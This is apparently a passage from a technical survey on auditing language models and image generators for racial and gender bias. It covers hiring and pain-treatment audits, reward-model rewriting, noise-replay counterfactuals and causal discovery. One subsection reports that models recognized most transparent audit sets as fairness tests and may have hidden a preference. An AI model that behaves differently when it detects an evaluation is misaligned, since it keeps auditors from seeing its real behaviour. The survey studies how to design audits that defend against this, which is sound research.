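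Testing many models or groups also produces false findings, since one test in twenty will pass the 5% threshold by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so with fourteen models the threshold for each is 0.36%. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of reported findings that are false.

### Fourteen models over three years

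Gao and colleagues got the following results for race. A positive gap favors White names.

| Model | Released | Only White name called back | Only Black name called back | Gap (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | May 2023 | 953 | 443 | +2.12 | +1.82 to +2.43 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Mar 2024 | 1,099 | 1,183 | −0.35 | −0.73 to +0.02 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Jul 2024 | 381 | 527 | −0.61 | −0.87 to −0.35 |
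| Llama-3.1-8B | Jul 2024 | 1,460 | 2,183 | −3.01 | −3.50 to −2.51 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Oct 2024 | 404 | 571 | −0.70 | −0.94 to −0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Nov 2024 | 428 | 467 | −0.16 | −0.40 to +0.07 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Jun 2025 | 926 | 1,016 | −0.37 | −0.73 to −0.01 |
| GPT-oss-120b | Aug 2025 | 1,382 | 1,421 | −0.16 | −0.61 to +0.27 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | Aug 2025 | 985 | 1,234 | −1.04 | −1.42 to −0.66 |
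| Grok-4.1-fast | Nov 2025 | 786 | 881 | −0.40 | −0.75 to −0.07 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Feb 2026 | 543 | 792 | −1.04 | −1.32 to −0.73 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Mar 2026 | 871 | 904 | −0.14 | −0.48 to +0.21 |
| Gemma-4-31B | Mar 2026 | 193 | 354 | −0.67 | −0.87 to −0.47 |
| GLM-5.1 | Apr 2026 | 511 | 895 | −1.60 | −1.91 to −1.29 |

Only the 2023 model favored White names, while seven of the later models clearly favored Black names. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also leaned toward Black names, but their gaps were not statistically significant after the Bonferroni correction. The other four showed no clear gap. The gender results, which cover thirteen of the models, look similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favored men by 1.92 points, ten models favored women by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, and two showed no clear gap.

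Gao and colleagues suggest that changes in post-training caused the reversal. That may be right, but comparing generations of models can't establish it, because there is only one model from 2023 and the later ones also differ from it in training text, size and design, and most come from a different developer. Such differences can matter a lot. Meta's Llama-3.1-8B had the largest gap in favor of Black names, while its Llama-3.3-70B, which came out four months later and is almost nine times the size, had almost none.

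The models also differ in their callback rates. GPT-3.5-turbo called back 91% of applicants and GPT-oss-120b only 13%, so different applicants were borderline for each model, and a name is most likely to change the decision for a borderline applicant. A direct test of the explanation would give the same pairs to one model before and after its post-training.

### A null result and what it rules out

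Audits from different research groups often disagree. Lukk (2026) proposed in *FairFund-Bench* that the format of the question is one reason. He gave 14 models appeals for financial help with rent, medical bills or education, under names that signal race and sex. The models favored minority claimants when they rated one appeal at a time, but penalized some of the same groups when they ranked several side by side.

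Vohra and Ravikiran tested whether this reversal also occurs in hiring, lending and triage. They sent 40,726 requests to five recent models, two with open weights (Qwen3.5-397B and Kimi K3) and three without (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.1 Pro). Each model rated applications from 1 to 5, made yes-or-no decisions, and ranked applicants in sets of four. Their main test, chosen before they collected data, was whether the difference between Black and White applicants in hiring reverses between rating and ranking.

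They found no reversal. None of their 36 planned comparisons (one each for Black, Hispanic, Asian and female applicants in every combination of three domains and three formats) was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. This alone is weak evidence against a reversal, because the interval for the main test included a reversal of the size that Lukk reported. Two further checks make the null result more informative.

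One test was to plant disparities of known size in the triage rankings and see whether the analysis recovered them. It estimated a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, and one of 0.25 as 0.19. It estimated disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 as 0.08 and 0.03, but the intervals for both included zero. The method can therefore find a large disparity but might miss one as small as those in dispute.

The other was an equivalence test, which reverses the usual burden of proof. The auditor chooses a margin, meaning a difference large enough to matter, and must show that the whole 90% interval for the measured difference lies inside it. Vohra and Ravikiran used Lukk's results to set margins of 0.090 points for ratings and 0.067 positions for rankings. In hiring, Black applicants got ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants, and the far end of the interval was 0.084, just inside the margin. The first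 interval for rankings was too wide, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranked applications and disclosed that they did this after seeing the result. The difference between Black and White applicants was then 0.008 positions, and the far end of the interval was 0.052.

In all three domains, these results rule out a rating advantage for Black applicants as large as the one Lukk found. In hiring, they also rule out a ranking gap of 0.067 positions between Black and White applicants. They do not rule out a smaller rating advantage, which may well be real, since it appeared in four of the five models. They also do not rule out a ranking penalty in lending or triage, where the smallest detectable differences were 0.132 and 0.232 positions. The margin for rankings comes from a penalty Lukk found for Asian claimants, but the narrow interval is for Black applicants, so a small penalty for Asian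 names in hiring remains possible.

The order of the applicants mattered about as much as their names. Being listed first raised an applicant's ranking by 0.11 positions, or 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest demographic difference in the rankings. It is unclear from the data which effect is larger. If an auditor always listed the White applicant first, the advantage of that position would look like racial bias, so each group should appear equally often in each position.

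### Models that recognize the test

In Vohra and Ravikiran's audit, the models gave four applicants with identical résumés but different names the same rank every time. They also tied every set in which the applicants differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood. When the researchers asked in an open question what the request was for, the models described 89% of both kinds of set as tests of fairness or bias. The models may have tied the applicants because they were otherwise identical, or because they recognized the test and hid a preference. The audit can't separate these explanations because both could apply to either kind of set. In either case, a tie doesn't show how the models would rank applicants with different qualifications.

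A disguised audit avoids the problem by giving the four applicants résumés of different quality. The auditor rotates the names across many sets so that each group appears equally often at each level of quality and in each position. No single set looks like a test, but the auditor can still measure the effect of race across all of them. The models never rated all four applicants in a set equally, and they described only 2% of the sets as fairness tests.

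That figure depends heavily on how the auditor asks. When a multiple-choice question listed "a test of fairness" as an option, the models picked it for 70% of the disguised sets. They also picked it for 74% of placebo sets, which had no difference in race or sex to detect, so the question was leading.

Lukk's results suggest that obvious tests can understate a disparity. When models divided $10,000 among claimants, the gap by race was $36 in transparent sets and $121 in disguised ones. The models may have recognized the transparent sets as tests, but the disguised sets also gave claimants different stories, which gave the models a reason to depart from equal shares. Audits that show one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues' did, seem less prone to this problem. When asked the open question, the models Vohra and Ravikiran tested did not describe any of the single applications as a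 fairness test.

### Pain management

In the United States, doctors give minority patients less pain treatment than White patients, and a model trained on medical text might learn to do the same. Young and Matthews tested 17 models in 24 configurations, some with extended reasoning on and some with it off. They used six cases of their own and 50 that a clinician had written for an earlier study. Each case appeared with eight combinations of race and sex, either stated outright or suggested by a name. For each version, the models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and made a decision about opioids.

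None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. On the clinician's cases, 237 of 238 differences in pain ratings were equivalent to zero within a quarter of a point. Correcting within each configuration separately left six significant differences, all in favor of Black patients and all in prompts that stated race outright. The largest was 0.17 points.

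The results for opioids are less reassuring. The margin had to be 16 percentage points to cover every difference in how often the models offered an opioid, and a disparity that large would matter to patients. Differences between models were far larger than any difference between patients that the audit detected. For the same White male patients, one model recommended the high dose in 6% of its answers and another in 93%.

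### Salaries and summaries

In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) found a much clearer gap. They made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models, playing either an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert, then estimated a salary for each version. Every model gave the men's versions higher estimates in both roles, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

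But these versions differed in more than the name. The men's also had a "Mr.", male pronouns and descriptions such as "technical lead", while the women's had descriptions such as "people manager". To separate these cues, Keita and colleagues took 300 résumés and paired each version of the name line (name, title and pronouns) with each version of the descriptions. The table shows how much making the name line or the descriptions male instead of female raised the salary estimate when the model acted as an ordinary recruiter.

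| Model | Male name line | Male descriptions | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.41% (not significant) | +1.03% | +0.62% |
| DeepSeek | +1.47% | +1.03% | +2.50% |
| Llama | +1.33% | +2.34% | +3.67% |
| Mistral | +1.19% | +2.48% | +3.67% |

The descriptions raised the estimate in all four models. The name line raised it in three, but in only one when the model played the senior expert. For GPT-4o-mini, an auditor who changed everything at once would find a premium for men that the name line doesn't explain.

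The models also recommended jobs, and their lists for the male and female versions of a résumé had few titles in common. A rerun of the same prompt was needed to tell whether this was steering by gender or random variation. In a small check on eight résumés, GPT-4o-mini's lists from two runs of the same prompt overlapped no more than its lists for a man and a woman did (0.517 and 0.527, where 1 means identical lists).

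Sometimes the name affects a decision indirectly, through text that one model writes and another reads. For *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) had four models write nearly a million summaries of résumés, each with three factual sentences and one that assessed the applicant's fit for the job. The factual sentences hardly changed with the name. The assessments usually changed little too, but occasionally they changed a lot. The summary of one résumé for a chief executive's job included the phrase "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and "staff management" under a Black man's name.

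Nghiem and colleagues then had two models score the applicants. When the scorers read the résumés directly, some groups consistently scored higher than others. When they read only the assessment, these differences mostly disappeared, but individual scores became less stable. The share of applicants whose score varied by two points or more across eight names rose from 5.4% to 14.0% with one scorer and from 8.1% to 20.6% with the other.

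Nghiem and colleagues describe this as a form of bias that group averages miss, but much of it seems to be ordinary instability. In 72% to 88% of the cases where changing the name produced an unusually large change in the assessment, changing only the random seed also produced a change that large. This instability doesn't make the process fair to the applicant, but a repair aimed at race or sex would leave most of the problem in place.

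### Why the audits disagree

One likely reason is the kind of output measured. Gao and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V3.1 called back women more often than men, by 2.12 points, while Keita and colleagues found that a DeepSeek model estimated lower salaries for women even when only the name line changed. The two audits may have used different versions, but the results are compatible either way, because a callback is a recommendation, whereas a salary estimate is partly a prediction about a labor market that pays women less. Lukk reports that in a single 2024 audit, GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B also preferred women when choosing among candidates but assigned them lower salaries.

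Format can't be the whole explanation, because audits with the same format have found opposite effects. Lukk lists six earlier audits that had models judge candidates one at a time, of which two found an advantage for women or minorities and four found a penalty. These audits also used different models, names and prompts, so comparing them doesn't isolate any one cause.

The estimated bias can also depend on the cue used to signal a group. Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026), in *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, compared several cues for the same group and found that the estimate changed in size and even in direction. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (2026) reports larger disparities with highly explicit cues than with subtle ones. This fits the pain audit, where the only differences to survive any correction came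 from prompts that stated the patient's race.

The choice of profiles may explain another conflict. Gao and colleagues found that Qwen3.5-397B favored Black names by 1.04 points, but Vohra and Ravikiran, who tested the same model and four others, found no overall gap in hiring decisions. Gao and colleagues used thousands of job postings, while Vohra and Ravikiran used only twelve résumés. If few of the twelve were borderline, changing the name would rarely have changed the decision. Neither audit tested this explanation.

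### Faults that create or hide a gap

The most basic fault is to use different applications for each group. Vohra and Ravikiran did this by accident in a side experiment on whether rewording the instructions changes the result. Their schedule for assigning names gave Black names to weaker résumés, which had an average rating of 2.96 in the main experiment, compared with 3.39 for the résumés given White names. One comparison then showed a penalty of 0.32 points for Black applicants. When the researchers compared the same résumés under both sets of names, the effect of the rewording was 0.01 points. An auditor can catch this fault by comparing the average quality of the groups' applications before looking at the results.

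Weak cues can hide an effect, because a model can't respond to a group it doesn't recognize. Keita and colleagues asked four models to identify the group each résumé was supposed to suggest. The models were almost always right about the Arab, Asian, Black and Hispanic versions, but identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones. Differences between the White versions and the others may therefore depend partly on how clearly a résumé suggests any group.

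A single odd name can have the opposite effect and create a gap. In the pain audit, the model Gemma 3 12B seemed to rate everyone else's pain slightly higher than a White man's. Young and Matthews had used two names for White men, and nearly all of the difference came from one of them. The other patients' ratings were 0.133 points higher than Greg Baker's but only 0.010 points higher than Todd Walsh's. If Greg Baker had been the only reference, the model would have looked biased against White men.

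The task can also prevent an effect from appearing. In a pilot, Young and Matthews included the patient's own pain rating in the case, and two of the four models copied it every time. These models gave the same ratings for every group because they had not assessed the pain themselves.

Forced rankings cause a different problem. If four applications are identical and the auditor forbids ties, the model has to rank one last for no good reason, and the order of the list may determine which one. Vohra and Ravikiran allowed ties to avoid this, so their null result doesn't show what the same models would do if an employer demanded a strict ranking.

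Finally, the results of an audit that uses one wording may not hold for another. Rewording the instructions made no detectable difference in Vohra and Ravikiran's corrected comparison, but the wording of the job advertisement can matter a great deal. In *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026) found that inclusive language led some models to favor non-White candidates, while language about cultural fit led some to penalize them. Gao and colleagues gave their models only the firm, job title, location and date from each posting, so their audit could not have detected this effect. An employer whose advertisements ask for a "cultural fit" should test the screener with those advertisements.

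## Building counterfactual texts and images when swapping a word is not enough

An auditor can swap the name on a résumé and leave the rest unchanged, but dialect affects the whole text. To test whether a screener penalizes African American English, the auditor has to rewrite the entire cover letter in standard English, and the new letter may also be shorter, more formal or less specific about the applicant's experience. If the score changes, any of these differences, rather than the dialect, could be the cause. Changing tone, apparent age or a face in a photograph poses the same problem.

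### A test built from templates

Zhang and colleagues wrote their own texts so that their edits would change only the intended attribute, and by the same amount in every version. They tested whether stereotypes make a language model misread its prompt, an error called a faithfulness hallucination. In one template, two neighbors get bad news, and one has to calm the other to save a coffee table. The model then has to say who reacted violently. In the pro-stereotype version, the violent neighbor has post-traumatic stress disorder and the calm one has wavy hair. The anti-stereotype version swaps the two descriptions, and a neutral version gives both neighbors the same attribute.

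Let H be 1 if the model's answer is wrong and 0 if it is right. The effect of moving from the pro-stereotype to the anti-stereotype version of one text is

effect = H(do(anti)) − H(do(pro))

which can be 1, 0 or −1. (This follows the signs in the study's results table, which are the reverse of those in its formula.) If b texts have an effect of 1 and c texts an effect of −1, the study's summary measure is the McNemar statistic with a sign attached:

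UCS = sign(b − c) × (b − c)² / (b + c)

UCS, or "unified causal significance", measures significance rather than effect size, so it grows with the dataset even when the effect is no stronger. For example, 30 texts against 10 gives a UCS of 10, while 300 against 100 gives a UCS of 100.

The study tested seven models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3-8B, on more than 11,000 texts about age, gender, disability, religion and socioeconomic status. Overall, every model made the most errors on anti-stereotype texts and the fewest on pro-stereotype texts. Of 105 tests (seven models, five kinds of stereotype, three pairs of versions), 85 were significant, when chance alone would produce about five. Anti-stereotype texts caused significantly more errors than neutral ones in 34 of 35 tests. Pro-stereotype texts reduced errors less reliably. They differed significantly from neutral ones in only 19 of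 35 tests, and GPT-4o-mini made more errors on pro-stereotype texts about gender than on neutral ones.

The kind of error the models made supports the causal interpretation. Stereotypes changed how often the models picked the wrong neighbor, but had no significant effect on how often they picked a bystander such as the friend with the guitar. An edit that only made the text harder to follow should have increased both errors. However, many of the texts share a template and so aren't independent, which means the test probably overstates how certain the result is.

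Writing by hand also keeps the texts plausible, which automatic rewriting doesn't guarantee. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) had a language model change the tone of a neutral question about folding clothes and then change it back. The resulting question was whether the clothes should be "frustratingly square". A model that gives this question a low score may be responding to the odd wording rather than the negative tone.

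### Rewriting a rewrite

Reber and colleagues studied reward models, which score a language model's answers during post-training so that training can favor the high-scoring ones. If a reward model penalizes a dialect, the penalty could carry over to every model trained with it. One way to measure an attribute's effect on the score is to have a language model rewrite each answer, changing only that attribute. But the rewriter they used, GPT-4o, nearly always corrected typos too. Since typos lower the score, comparing an original with its rewrite mixes the effect of the attribute with the effect of better spelling.

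Their solution is to rewrite the text a second time, restoring the original attribute, and compare the two rewrites. Let R be the score and Re(y, w) a rewrite of text y with the attribute set to w. For a text that has the attribute, the estimated effect is

δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0))

and for a text that lacks it,

δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

RATE's estimate is the average of δ over all the texts. The rewriter produces both texts in each comparison, so both have clean spelling and the effect of the typos cancels.

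The researchers tested this with an attribute that shouldn't matter, namely whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to the reviews that did. One began "It wsa great to see smoe of my favorite stasr", and got these scores:

| Version | Starts with a vowel | Typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

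Comparing the original with the first rewrite gives an effect of −7.6 − (−5.6) = −2.0, as if the reward model penalized vowels. Comparing the two rewrites gives 0. Over the whole set of reviews, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as the researchers added more typos, while RATE's stayed close to zero.

The errors cancel only if the rewriter makes the same unwanted changes in both directions and the effect of those changes on the score doesn't depend on the attribute. The first condition is doubtful for dialect. A rewriter might add slang whenever it produces African American English and formality whenever it produces standard English, and RATE would then count both as part of the dialect's effect. The typo test wouldn't reveal this, because the rewriter would add the same slang however many typos the originals contained. To catch this, someone who knows both dialects would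 have to read a sample of the rewrites.

On leading reward models, simple comparisons of averages gave much larger effects than RATE did for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller effects for positive tone. Much of reward models' apparent preference for long answers may therefore come from other qualities that long answers tend to have. The company NCSOFT had built one of the models to correct several biases in an earlier one, including its preference for length. By RATE's estimate, the correction reduced the preference for length less than it seemed to, and it may have introduced a penalty for complexity. The study didn't test attributes linked to social groups or establish how far a reward model's preferences carry over to the language models trained with it.

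### Comparing texts that people have already written

An auditor who has a thousand real cover letters with their scores, but cannot have the screener score new ones, has to compare letters in different dialects and adjust for everything else in them. *Isolated Causal Effects of Natural Language* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2024) calls the target of this comparison the isolated effect, which is the effect of the attribute when the rest of the text has the same distribution in both groups. The natural effect also includes the effects of whatever usually accompanies the attribute.

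To adjust for the rest of the text, a program must first summarize it as a set of numbers, and any summary leaves something out. If the missing part affects the score and is more common in one dialect, the estimate suffers from omitted-variable bias. Lin and colleagues give a limit on its size:

|bias| ≤ σ × ν × C_Y × C_D

σ is the typical error in predicting the score from the summary, and ν increases when the adjustment has to give a few unusual letters very large weights. C_Y and C_D measure how much the missing information would add to the predictions and to the weights. Nobody can calculate these two from the data, so the auditor has to try plausible values. Suppose the dialect appears to lower the score by 4 points, and σ × ν is 20. The missing information could reverse the sign of the effect only if C_Y × C_D exceeded 4/20, or 0.2.

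A more detailed summary reduces σ, but it can also make the dialect too easy to predict. If 98% of the letters with a certain summary are in one dialect, each letter in the remaining 2% gets a weight of 50, so a few letters can determine the result.

The method worked well on product reviews with simulated outcomes, where the estimates approached the true effect as the summary grew from two categories of words to nine. It was much less informative on real posts about two weight-loss drugs, because every interval it produced included both zero and the result of the clinical trial used for comparison.

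Some relevant information isn't in the text. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael, 2026) gives the example of who wrote or labeled it. A better summary can't supply this information, which is a good reason to run an experiment with rewritten letters whenever the screener is available.

### Replaying the sampler's noise

When the model itself writes the text, the auditor can change the sex in the prompt and let the model do the rewriting. Chatzi and colleagues use a sampler that makes it easy to replay the randomness behind the original story. At each step, it picks

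next token = the token t with the largest log p(t) + U(t)

where p(t) is the token's probability and U(t) is a random number from the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. With this kind of noise, each token wins with exactly its probability p(t). All the randomness is in U, so the program can keep U, change the prompt, recalculate the probabilities and generate the text again.

Suppose the only two possible tokens are "engineer" and "nurse", and their noise values are 0.5 and 0.7.

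| Prompt | Engineer | Nurse | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| About a man | log 0.6 + 0.5 = −0.01 | log 0.4 + 0.7 = −0.22 | Engineer |
| About a woman | log 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.70 | log 0.7 + 0.7 = 0.34 | Nurse |

With different noise, the engineer might have stayed an engineer. In half of the stories where the man is an engineer (0.3/0.6), the character keeps the job when he becomes a woman. With new random numbers, only 30% would. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the method always favors the original token in this way. This property, called counterfactual stability, means that the original token can be replaced only by one whose probability has changed by a larger factor. If the new prompt had raised the probability of "engineer" from 0.6 to 0.7, every engineer would have stayed an engineer.

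Chatzi and colleagues used the method on 158 fictional census records generated by Ministral-8B-Instruct, a small open model. When they changed the race of Native American or Native Hawaiian people to any other, the level of education rose on average. When they changed the race of Asian Americans, it fell. Changing their race to Black also moved some Asian Americans from science and engineering jobs to jobs related to the humanities.

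An auditor who has a finished text but not the random numbers used to generate it can still infer what they might have been. Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024) do this one token at a time in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models*. Their program draws a value for the chosen token's sum of log-probability and noise, draws smaller values for the other tokens' sums, and subtracts the log-probabilities to leave the noise.

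They used the inferred noise to check whether edits to a model change only what they should. They had models continue sentences from Wikipedia, then regenerated each continuation with an edited model and the same noise. An edit aimed at gender also changed continuations unrelated to gender. Another edit was meant to make the model place the Louvre in Rome instead of Paris. It often changed other details in sentences about the museum, and 45.4% of the new sentences still put the Louvre in Paris. A repair for bias could have similar side effects, and comparing texts generated with the same noise makes them easier to see.

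### Why the answer depends on the noise model

Gumbel noise is one way to draw tokens with the right probabilities. Another is to divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one per token, each as long as that token's probability, and pick the token whose segment contains a single random number. The two methods give the same counterfactuals when there are two tokens, but can give very different ones when there are three or more.

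Suppose a prompt about a man gives probabilities of 50% for engineer, 30% for teacher and 20% for nurse, while the same prompt about a woman gives 20%, 30% and 50%. In one story the man is a teacher. The table shows what job the character would have had as a woman.

| Sampler | Teacher | Nurse | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Line, in the order engineer, teacher, nurse | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Line, in the order teacher, engineer, nurse | 100% | 0% | 0% |
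| Gumbel noise | 77% | 23% | 0% |
| New random numbers | 30% | 50% | 20% |

All four rows are consistent with the same probabilities for each prompt, so running the two prompts a million times wouldn't show which row is right. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge this and defend Gumbel noise partly by precedent, since researchers have long modeled people as choosing the option with the highest noisy score. They also prove that if each token gets its own independent noise, only Gumbel noise reproduces a language model's probabilities. The proof doesn't rule out the line, because the line uses one random number for all the tokens.

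Chatzi and colleagues tried both samplers on Llama 3 8B-Instruct. Texts replayed with the line sampler were less similar to the originals than those replayed with Gumbel noise, but more similar than texts generated with new random numbers.

A developer can check the sampler in the software, but an outsider has to assume a noise model. It's therefore safer for an outsider to report average effects, which don't depend on that assumption, or to report individual counterfactuals under more than one sampler.

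### Faces and other images

Diffusion models, the most common kind of image generator, start with random noise and remove a little of it at each step until a picture appears. Rasal, Kori and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Counterfactual Generation with Semantic Abduction*, use such a model to edit a picture in the three steps of counterfactual reasoning:

1. Abduction: run the generator backward from the picture, given its current attributes, to recover the starting noise.
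2. Action: set the chosen attribute to its new value, and use the causal graph to update the attributes that depend on it.
3. Prediction: run the generator forward from the same noise with the new attributes.

The recovered noise preserves the picture's layout but not always the person's identity. Rasal and colleagues therefore add a second code that describes the picture's general content and stays fixed while the generator runs. They find a trade-off between keeping the person recognizable and making the intended change.

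Simply asking an image generator for "the same person, but older" can change other features too, because generators learn which features appear together in their training pictures. *Causal-Adapter* (2026) gives examples from an early version of its own system, which attached a causal graph to an existing image generator but didn't yet keep the attributes properly separate. Adding a beard to a woman made her whole face look more male, and making somebody bald could change their skin color or age. An auditor who used such pictures to test for bias against bald men might be measuring bias by age or race instead.

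The full version gives each attribute its own token in the prompt and trains these tokens to stay distinct. It can then produce a woman with a beard who still looks like a woman. But the edits don't always succeed. When a classifier checked whether each edited face had the intended attribute, changes of gender scored 99.9 out of 100, but baldness scored 58.8, age 58.5 and beards 52.1. Some of these apparent failures may be classifier errors. If the rest are real, an audit of apparent age would often compare two faces that look about the same age, and could miss a real bias.

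The causal graph determines what should change along with the chosen attribute. If the graph has an arrow from gender to beard, changing a man into a woman also removes the beard. That is correct for measuring the total effect of gender, but measuring its effect with facial hair fixed requires keeping the beard.

To find out how much the graph matters, the researchers used artificial pictures of a pendulum, a light and the pendulum's shadow, where physics determines the correct graph. They moved the light and measured the errors in the new pictures.

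| Graph | Pendulum angle | Light position | Shadow length | Shadow position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.183 | 0.173 | 0.235 | 0.155 |
| Wrong | 0.040 | 0.062 | 0.104 | 0.033 |
| Correct | 0.035 | 0.041 | 0.051 | 0.033 |

Without a graph, moving the light could also move the pendulum, because the generator relied on correlations in its training pictures. The wrong graph produced twice the error in the shadow's length that the correct graph did, but it was still much better than no graph. When the researchers moved the pendulum instead, the wrong graph gave a slightly smaller error for the pendulum's angle than the correct graph (0.011 against 0.014).

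The experiment included only one wrong graph, and a worse one might have made a larger difference. Even so, the small differences are a warning for work on faces, where an auditor could have the wrong graph and still get edits that look convincing, with no law of physics to check them against.

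## Learning the causal graph when it is not known

An auditor who doesn't know the causal graph can try to infer it from data or experiments, a process called causal discovery. Data alone usually fit several graphs. Experiments can rule some of them out, and they are easy to run on a generative model.

### What correlations can settle

Suppose an auditor checks an image generator's pictures of librarians and records whether each one is set indoors, whether the librarian's clothes are formal and whether the librarian is smiling. Half the pictures are set indoors. The clothes are formal in 80% of the indoor pictures and 20% of the outdoor ones. In both settings, 30% of the librarians in formal clothes smile, compared with 70% of those in informal clothes.

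These figures could come from a chain, in which the setting affects the clothes and the clothes affect the expression (setting → clothes → smile), or from a fork, in which the clothes affect both the setting and the expression (setting ← clothes → smile). Either way, 38% of librarians smile indoors and 62% outdoors, and the difference disappears among librarians dressed alike. *Conditional Independence Tests for Constraint-Based Causal Discovery* (Averin, Moysiadis and Katakis, 2026) explains that the chain, the reversed chain and the fork all imply this independence and no other. They form a Markov equivalence class, a set of graphs that independence tests cannot tell apart.

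In a collider (setting → clothes ← smile), by contrast, setting and smile would be unrelated overall but correlated among librarians dressed alike. Chains and forks don't produce this pattern, so the data can identify a collider.

### The PC algorithm

The PC algorithm, which *Causal Structure Learning* (2017) says is named after its inventors Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, searches for these patterns among any number of variables:

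1. Join every pair of variables with a line.
2. Test whether the two variables in each pair are independent, first on their own, then with one neighboring variable held fixed, then two, and so on. If any test finds independence, remove the line and record which variables were fixed.
3. Find each trio in which two unjoined variables are both joined to a third. If the third was not among the fixed variables when their line was removed, it is a collider, so draw both arrows into it.
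4. Give directions to as many remaining lines as possible without creating a new collider or a loop.

On the librarian pictures, PC removes the line between setting and smile when it holds clothes fixed. Clothes therefore can't be a collider, and PC leaves the other two lines without arrows.

The method depends on four assumptions. Each variable must be independent of everything it doesn't affect, once its direct causes are known (the causal Markov condition). Every independence in the data must come from the shape of the graph, not coincidence (faithfulness). There must be no unmeasured common causes (causal sufficiency), and the statistical tests must give correct results.

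Averin and colleagues show how two effects that cancel out violate faithfulness. Suppose a story-writing model gives women more education, which raises their salaries by 5 points, but the word "woman" directly lowers salaries by 5 points. Sex and salary are then uncorrelated, so PC removes the line between them. Because it did so without holding education fixed, it treats education as a collider and concludes that salary affects education rather than the reverse.

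Averin and colleagues consider correct test results the most fragile assumption in practice. One wrong result can add or remove a line in the graph, which can then give other lines the wrong direction. For categorical variables such as age group and ethnicity, the usual test compares the count in each cell of a table with the count expected under independence, and the number of cells grows quickly as more variables are held fixed. Holding ethnicity, age group and expression fixed, with six, three and four categories respectively, divides the pictures into 72 groups. A set of 48 pictures would leave at least a third of those groups empty.

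### Hidden causes and selected samples

The generator may have learned from the photos of two agencies, one of which favors formal clothes and serious faces. If nobody recorded which agency each photo came from, PC will join clothes and expression with a line, as if one affected the other. *Learning Sparse Causal Models is not NP-hard* (2013) explains that hidden causes can also stop PC from removing false lines elsewhere, because the variables it needs to hold fixed may not be neighbors of the pair.

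FCI, short for Fast Causal Inference, drops the assumption that every common cause has been measured. It starts with the same search as PC, then tests further sets of variables that could separate a pair when hidden causes are present. Finally it marks both ends of each remaining line. If nobody selected the sample, the marks have these meanings:

- A → B means that A affects B, directly or through other variables.
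- A ↔ B means that neither affects the other and they share a hidden cause.
- A circle at one end means that the data don't settle which mark belongs there.

If only clothes and expression were recorded, FCI would put a circle at both ends of the edge between them, which is less informative than an arrow but not false.

Selecting a sample by a collider creates a misleading correlation, as in the editor's stories, which were all either well written or about the rich. Spirtes, Meek and Richardson (2013) point out in *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* that a larger sample doesn't remove this correlation. FCI can still give valid conclusions from a sample selected this way, but usually fewer of them.

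FCI also depends on the same fallible tests. When *See Me, Believe Me* (2024) applied it to patients' demographic data, both the connections between variables and the directions of the arrows varied with the significance threshold (0.01, 0.05 or 0.1).

### Changing the picture instead of observing it

If the auditor could set one feature of the librarian pictures and let the generator draw the rest, the chain and the fork would give different results.

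| Intervention | Result under the chain | Result under the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Set every picture indoors | 38% smile | 50% smile |
| Set every picture outdoors | 62% smile | 50% smile |
| Make all clothes formal | 50% are indoors | 80% are indoors |

Editing a prompt only approximates this kind of control. Adding "outdoors" changes a word, and the generator may associate that word with smiling whatever setting it draws. An arrow found by editing prompts therefore runs from the wording to a feature of the picture, and not necessarily from one feature to another.

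An auditor also has to decide which features to test. *TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023) used GPT-3 to choose them. For each prompt, GPT-3 listed dimensions along which the pictures might be biased and wrote altered prompts for each dimension. Stable Diffusion then generated 48 pictures for the original prompt and 48 for each altered prompt. MiniGPT-v2 answered questions about each picture, and TIBET counted the concepts in the answers.

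TIBET's similarity score compares two sets of images by adding up the smaller of the two counts for each concept and dividing by the sum of the larger counts. For example, if the original prompt produces 36 men and 12 women and the "male" version produces 48 men, the score on gender alone is 36/60, or 0.60. If the "female" version produces 48 women, its score is 12/84, or 0.14. A large gap between the scores suggests that the original images lean toward one version.

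People agreed with 90% of the dimensions GPT-3 proposed, but GPT-3 proposed only 54% of the dimensions they considered relevant. That share rose to 87% for social biases such as gender and age. An auditor who relies on such a list will therefore miss some of the more unusual associations.

TIBET also showed that changing one attribute can shift another. Pharmacists were more often men when the prompt placed them in Asia or Africa than when it gave no location, and less often men when it placed them in Europe. TIBET didn't measure how much balancing one attribute would help or harm another.

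### BiasConnect

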